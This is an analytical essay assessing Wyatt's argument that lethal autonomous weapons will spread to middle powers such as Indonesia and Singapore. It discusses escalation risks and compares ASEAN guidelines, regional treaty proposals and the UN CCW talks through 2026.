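If they are right, the levelling effect fails early, because Indonesia might own some drones and still be unable to fight a campaign with them. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, the two and three co-authors (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) treat air warfare as a lasting competition between hiding and finding. The title directly challenges Wyatt's use of drones as the forerunner of a military revolution.

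Wyatt agrees with the wider literature that Southeast Asian states lack the communications, intelligence and data systems to operate drones across continents as the United States does, but he argues that they don't need to. Indonesia wants to watch its own waters and Singapore wants to protect its harbour, and simpler, shorter-range drones can do both. Israel and China had already shown that uncrewed systems could be useful for security close to home.

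The reply works for patrols and surveillance. It is weaker for deterring a great power, because to threaten warships, even near its own coast, a state must find them, track them and keep its weapons working under attack. Autonomy would remove some of this burden, since a weapon that chooses its own targets does not need a constant link to a pilot, but the weapon would still need bases, maintenance and good information about the enemy.

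Wyatt also concedes, at the end of his chapter on the development of LAWS, that at first probably only large, wealthy states will be able to acquire full LAWS and use them effectively. This brings him much closer to the Gillis. The claim about low barriers then applies mainly to supervised and partly autonomous weapons. That position is reasonable but much narrower than the statement that LAWS have uniquely low barriers.

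### Which weapons are within reach

Sorting the weapons by sophistication, as RUSI does in its 2024 paper, resolves much of the dispute. The simplest, which RUSI calls "minimum viable product", are homemade weapons built from commercial parts. "Military off the shelf" weapons are finished products that a buyer can order, including air defence systems. "Boutique" weapons are complex systems designed for a particular task, such as attacking one part of an enemy's strategic defences.

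The Gillis' argument fits the boutique weapons best. RUSI thinks these are unlikely to spread beyond the wealthiest states because they cost so much to develop and maintain. In its summary of a launch event for its paper *The Proliferation Risk of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, RUSI also limits them to states with the organisation to use them effectively.

Wyatt's argument is stronger for the simpler groups of weapons. According to RUSI, off-the-shelf weapons were already spreading rapidly to anyone with enough money, and will and ethics limit military autonomy more than technology does. Most of what Wyatt recommends for Indonesia, and much of what he expects in Singapore, belongs in this group. A buyer still needs people who can operate and maintain such a weapon, but not the industry to build it, so the Gillis' point about manufacturing doesn't apply.

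The same RUSI analysis poses a problem for Wyatt because it rates the boutique weapons as the most destabilising. The weapons that middle powers can get most easily therefore tend to matter least individually. Advanced conventional weapons also still had an edge over the simpler autonomous ones in many areas, so a state that can afford both may sensibly buy the conventional weapon first. Singapore, for instance, chose to buy four F-35 fighters in 2019. Being able to adopt autonomous weapons doesn't give a state a reason to make them the centre of its defence.

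### Goldfarb's review

Goldfarb raises the cost problem in his otherwise favourable review. He considers the two case studies the book's most important contribution and praises their detail, sourcing and attention to less obvious factors such as national culture. He also finds the comparison useful for readers interested in other regions.

Goldfarb objects that a weapon can be expensive even if making it autonomous is cheap. The software has to go into a new or existing platform, and the platforms that could affect the whole of Southeast Asia are expensive. He gives long-range aircraft and ships, hypersonic weapons and space systems as examples. He contrasts them with the point-defence gun at the start of the book, which is much cheaper and easier to automate but has a mostly local effect.

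This is a strong objection to Wyatt's broadest claim. It is less damaging to limited adoption, because Indonesia and Singapore mostly want local effects.

Goldfarb's complaint that the book is a snapshot applies to its dates as well as its technology. In the thesis, Wyatt cited a US Joint Forces Command estimate that LAWS could reach their demonstration point by 2025. Writing his review that year, Goldfarb judged that publicly known AI was still too immature to put safely into such weapons, though he thought the demonstration was near.

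The ratings for the two countries can go out of date too. Wyatt expected Indonesia's capacity to improve as its economy grew and the technology matured. He quoted the head of Pindad, who estimated in 2016 that the Indonesian arms industry needed another five to ten years to make advanced weapons that could compete internationally. On that estimate, the "low" rating for Indonesia's industry would need revising between 2021 and 2026.

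## Whether the spread endangers Southeast Asia, and what rules would help

In the thesis, Wyatt argues that even modest autonomous weapons could make Southeast Asia less stable. He worries that governments will distrust each other's software, take risks with machines that they would not take with crews, and lose control of clashes that happen too fast for people to stop. But he also thinks uncrewed patrols could make the region's seas safer, so he proposes shared rules for using the weapons instead of a ban.

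### How a conflict could start

A government can't easily check what the software on its neighbour's patrol boats does, even though it can count the boats. Wyatt, following Horowitz, argues that this worsens the security dilemma because neighbours arm in response when they can't tell how capable the boats are or what their owner intends.

Wyatt uses the term "arms race" cautiously, noting that scholars have no agreed test for one and that some military spending, such as Indonesia's investment in its arms industry, has economic motives. New purchases are therefore weak evidence of a race unless a government made them in response to a neighbour.

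Wyatt also worries that leaders will take more risks when no crew can die. A government might fly an uncrewed aircraft over a disputed island to make a point, knowing that it could deny responsibility or accept the loss. The other government might shoot the aircraft down, assuming that destroying a machine would not start a war. Without agreed rules, either could misjudge the other.

Wyatt concedes that recent incidents between Turkey and Russia, and between Iran and the United States, did not lead to an armed response. The American case is stronger evidence against his argument than he admits. In June 2019 President Trump called off a strike on Iran after it shot down an American drone, saying that killing people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Wyatt answers that such incidents still cause resentment, and that leaders who have backed down once may feel less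 able to do so again.

The third danger is machine error. In 1991 an automatic Phalanx gun on the American frigate USS Jarrett misidentified chaff, the metal strips that ships release to confuse missiles, as a threat. The gun, which technically had a human supervisor, fired, and some of its rounds hit the battleship USS Missouri. Wyatt says no one was hurt, mainly because the Missouri was well outside the gun's effective range. In 2007 a South African anti-aircraft cannon malfunctioned and killed nine South African soldiers.

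Each accident involved only one country's forces, so they are good evidence of error but not of escalation. To illustrate escalation, Wyatt has to imagine two armed machines meeting in contested waters. One fires, nearby units join in, and investigators may never establish why it happened. He compares this to stock market "flash crashes", in which prices collapse within minutes as trading programs react to each other.

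Software may also fail to recognise a show of force that people would understand. In July 2019 South Korean aircraft fired more than 300 warning shots near a Russian military plane, and the confrontation ended there. Wyatt fears that an autonomous weapon might treat a similar gesture as an attack. He adds that the number of possible clashes grows as more states acquire the weapons. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow kept close control of their nuclear weapons, so they mostly had to understand only each other, whereas autonomous weapons could bring any two neighbours into conflict.

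### The case for uncrewed patrols

Southeast Asian states have long coastlines and small navies, and they often use warships for police work. Wyatt cites an Australian Strategic Policy Institute comparison in which the Triton, a large surveillance drone, covered almost 10 square kilometres more per dollar of operating cost than the crewed Poseidon aircraft. The Wave Glider, a small ocean-going craft, can watch a stretch of sea for up to a year and costs far less than a patrol boat. It could report a suspicious ship to the information centre that Asian states run to combat piracy, and a crewed vessel could then investigate.

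Uncrewed craft also need less secrecy than warships, so neighbours could operate them together and share what they find. Wyatt thinks they would be a less provocative way to assert a claim to disputed waters, provided there is proper monitoring and regulation.

Wyatt therefore uses the absence of a crew to argue both that uncrewed craft are less provocative and that they invite provocation. Both can be true, because incidents may become more common but less serious. The benefits he promises come mostly from surveillance, which the Triton and the Wave Glider can do unarmed. The danger he describes comes mainly from armed machines that choose their own targets, so a state that used unarmed patrol craft could avoid much of the danger and still gain most of the benefits.

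### Thailand, Cambodia and Myanmar

Thailand and Cambodia fought in July 2025 along a border they have disputed for decades. Armed drones did some of the damage, as Mei Ching Liu of RSIS, a Singaporean research school, noted in *Southeast Asia Can't Afford to Sit Out the "Killer Robots" Debate* (2025). She describes drones as the forerunner of LAWS, and does not claim that autonomous weapons took part or that drones started the fighting. The conflict is good evidence that ASEAN neighbours will use drones against each other, but not that drones make them more likely to fight.

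Ngô Di Lân, a researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam, uses the same conflict as a warning in *Time for an ASEAN agreement on lethal AI* (2025), an article for the Lowy Institute in Australia. The July clashes ended when the two countries' leaders met and agreed a ceasefire, although fighting resumed in December. Ngô asks readers to imagine the next round fought with loitering munitions and ground robots, when events could go "from detection to detonation in seconds". That speed could leave a local commander no chance to stop an attack, but it would not necessarily prevent leaders from negotiating afterwards, since a war of very fast engagements can still last for days or weeks.

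In Myanmar, civil war followed the military coup of February 2021. Resistance groups converted cheap commercial drones into small bombers, and the army also used drones heavily. This supports Wyatt's claim that civilian technology can help a weaker side, and it suggests that his thesis should have given armed groups more attention. However, the war began for political reasons, and people controlled most of the drones remotely. A civil war is also a poor test of his theory about neighbouring states that arm out of mutual distrust.

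We therefore learn little from either conflict about the danger specific to autonomy. Evidence from elsewhere is still limited. Ngô cites a UN report that Kargu-2 drones in Libya may have pursued retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), describes autonomous weapons as already in use and spreading fast, but activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say there have been only a few instances of forces deploying drones that can strike independently.

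### Wyatt's proposal for ASEAN

Wyatt considers three possible sources of rules. A dominant state could impose them, but he thinks the United States missed that chance with drones. It did not try to set norms until 2015 and 2016, by which time it no longer dominated the market. The UN could produce them, but its talks had stalled. That leaves regional organisations, and he compares four forums led by ASEAN:

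- The East Asia Summit brings together the leaders of the ASEAN states and eight others, including China, Russia and the United States. Wyatt expects the same disagreements there as at the UN, and doubts that a leaders' summit can organise practical defence cooperation.
- The ASEAN Regional Forum had 27 members when he wrote and a reputation as a "talk shop". It has been useful for subjects such as humanitarian aid but avoids the most sensitive disputes.
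- The ADMM-Plus brings ASEAN's defence ministers together with those of the same eight outside states. It has expert groups on practical subjects such as maritime security and mine clearance, but China or the United States could delay an agreement.
- The ADMM, the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting, includes only ASEAN members and connects the militaries that would use the weapons.

Wyatt recommends that the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting (ADMM) set up an expert working group on autonomous and remote-operated weapons, as it had recently agreed to do for cybersecurity. The group would agree on a definition of these weapons, acceptable uses, and how a military should respond when it encounters another state's uncrewed craft.

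Wyatt's models are the ADMM's guidelines on encounters between military aircraft, adopted in 2018, and on encounters at sea, adopted in July 2019. Both are voluntary and create no new legal obligations. They take definitions and procedures from existing agreements, such as the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and the international rules for preventing collisions. They are only seven and six pages long, and Wyatt found some parts disappointingly vague. He still thinks even this much agreement on autonomous weapons would be a significant step.

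The guidelines apply only on the high seas, because ASEAN governments would not accept limits inside their own territory. Wyatt suggests offering shared technology and personnel exchanges in return for wider limits. Singapore would gain less from this than Indonesia, Vietnam or Malaysia. He also raises the possibility of a permanent agency, modelled on the region's anti-piracy agreement, to share information and coordinate patrols.

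The high-seas limit is a serious weakness, because rules modelled closely on the existing guidelines would not have covered the land border where Thailand and Cambodia fought, and claimants could dispute whether they applied in much of the South China Sea. Sharing technology, the proposed inducement, could also speed up the spread that Wyatt considers dangerous. Sharing only unarmed patrol craft and their support systems would make more sense.

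Wyatt's choice of forum looks sensible after the October 2026 meetings in Cebu, in the Philippines. China's defence ministry accused Philippine politicians of obstructing China's participation in the ADMM-Plus, and nine countries did not send their defence ministers, according to the Chinese state media article *How the Philippines put up barriers to China’s participation in ADMM-Plus* (Global Times, 2026).

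But excluding China from the talks does not remove its influence. ASEAN decides by consensus, and Wyatt recalls that its members failed to issue a joint statement in 2012, which many observers took as a sign that China could use individual members to block the rest.

### A ban, or a narrower regional treaty

Wyatt opposes a pre-emptive ban. He thinks it would no longer work, because dozens of governments, companies and other organisations are already developing the underlying technology, much of it for civilian use. A ban would also mean losing the benefits he expects for surveillance and peacekeeping.

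Both reasons are strongest as arguments against a ban on development. The coalition Stop Killer Robots argues for a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons, regulate others and require meaningful human control. Such a treaty could restrict what commanders deploy while still letting companies write navigation software and allowing unarmed patrols. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the campaign urged governments to start negotiations that November, while they still had time to act.

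Unlike ASEAN guidelines, a global treaty could also bind the United States and China in Southeast Asian waters, but it would be difficult to get them to join. Stop Killer Robots wants negotiations to begin with whichever states are willing. The precedent is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which governments agreed while working outside the CCW. Most of the world's states have joined it, although China, Russia and the United States have not. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might establish a norm that even states outside it would hesitate to break. But a small state persuaded by Wyatt's argument about deterrence might not want to give up weapons that the great powers kept.

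Ngô proposes a narrower agreement, modelled on the treaty that made Southeast Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone. It would:

- forbid weapons that select and strike human targets without further human oversight;
- require that a person be able to veto any lethal action;
- set up a hotline for incidents and require notice of tests;
- suspend the riskiest deployments for at least three to five years.

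The agreement would take effect once a set number of states had ratified it, so one reluctant government could not block it. Outside powers could act as observers and would be invited to respect its rules. In arguing for early action, Ngô also questions Wyatt's confidence in copying foreign equipment and methods. Ngô warns that imported hardware, software and training will carry their makers' assumptions about when to use force, which may not suit crowded sea lanes or porous land borders.

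Ngô's plan deals more directly with the danger of machines acting too fast, but compliance would be hard to check. The Southeast Asian states that signed the nuclear treaty in 1995 gave up weapons that none of them had, and inspectors can look for nuclear material, whereas a human veto may depend on a software setting that the owner can change. Wyatt's guidelines partly avoid this problem because they would govern visible behaviour, such as how close a craft comes and whether it gives a warning. They seem easier to start with, but they would do little to stop a state that had decided to use an autonomous weapon.

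### What governments have done since

ASEAN, the forum Wyatt recommended, has taken a step in the direction he wanted. Its defence ministers issued a statement on artificial intelligence in February 2025. Later that year, according to Ngô, its foreign ministers welcomed the statement and expressed concern about the effect of autonomous weapons on global security and regional stability. Ngô was still calling for agreed limits on the weapons afterwards.

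Singapore took over the ADMM chair on 29 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore takes over ASEAN defence meetings chairmanship from the Philippines* (2026). It also held the chair in 2018, when the ministers adopted the air guidelines, so it has experience of steering this kind of agreement.

Singapore has also joined the UN process, becoming a party to the CCW in 2023. Liu reports that other governments praised its practical contributions to the expert talks. In September 2025 it joined Australia, Britain, Canada and others in supporting a statement about considering the next steps, but the statement did not call for negotiations. That cautious position would fit well with voluntary regional guidelines.

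In December 2025, Indonesia had still not joined the CCW, whose only Southeast Asian parties were Cambodia, Laos, the Philippines and Singapore. Liu describes the region's positions as generally unclear, though the Philippines supports a binding treaty. Thailand, attending as an observer, joined a call for negotiations soon after its July fighting with Cambodia. This suggests that experience of drone warfare can lead a government to seek rules, even if it also buys more weapons.

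Liu thinks more governments in the region should take part because the definition of LAWS could affect equipment they already own or want. Under the working definition that the UN experts had reached by May 2025, LAWS can select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. This might include Vietnam's automatic ship-defence guns and the loitering munitions that interest Indonesia and Malaysia.

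The UN experts agreed on a text in September 2026, finishing their work, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. By then, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW, as Human Rights Watch reported in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

At the CCW's review conference that November, the 128 parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but they did not open treaty negotiations or decide whether the accord would be binding. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The parties decide by consensus, and Russia also raised procedural objections. Some observers and former military officials now want states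 to consider a process outside the CCW.

Wyatt was right that the UN would not produce binding rules soon. The delay strengthens his case for interim guidelines, because waiting for the UN to finish would leave the region without agreed rules until at least 2028. ASEAN could borrow from the experts' definition and text, much as the ADMM borrowed from the law of the sea.
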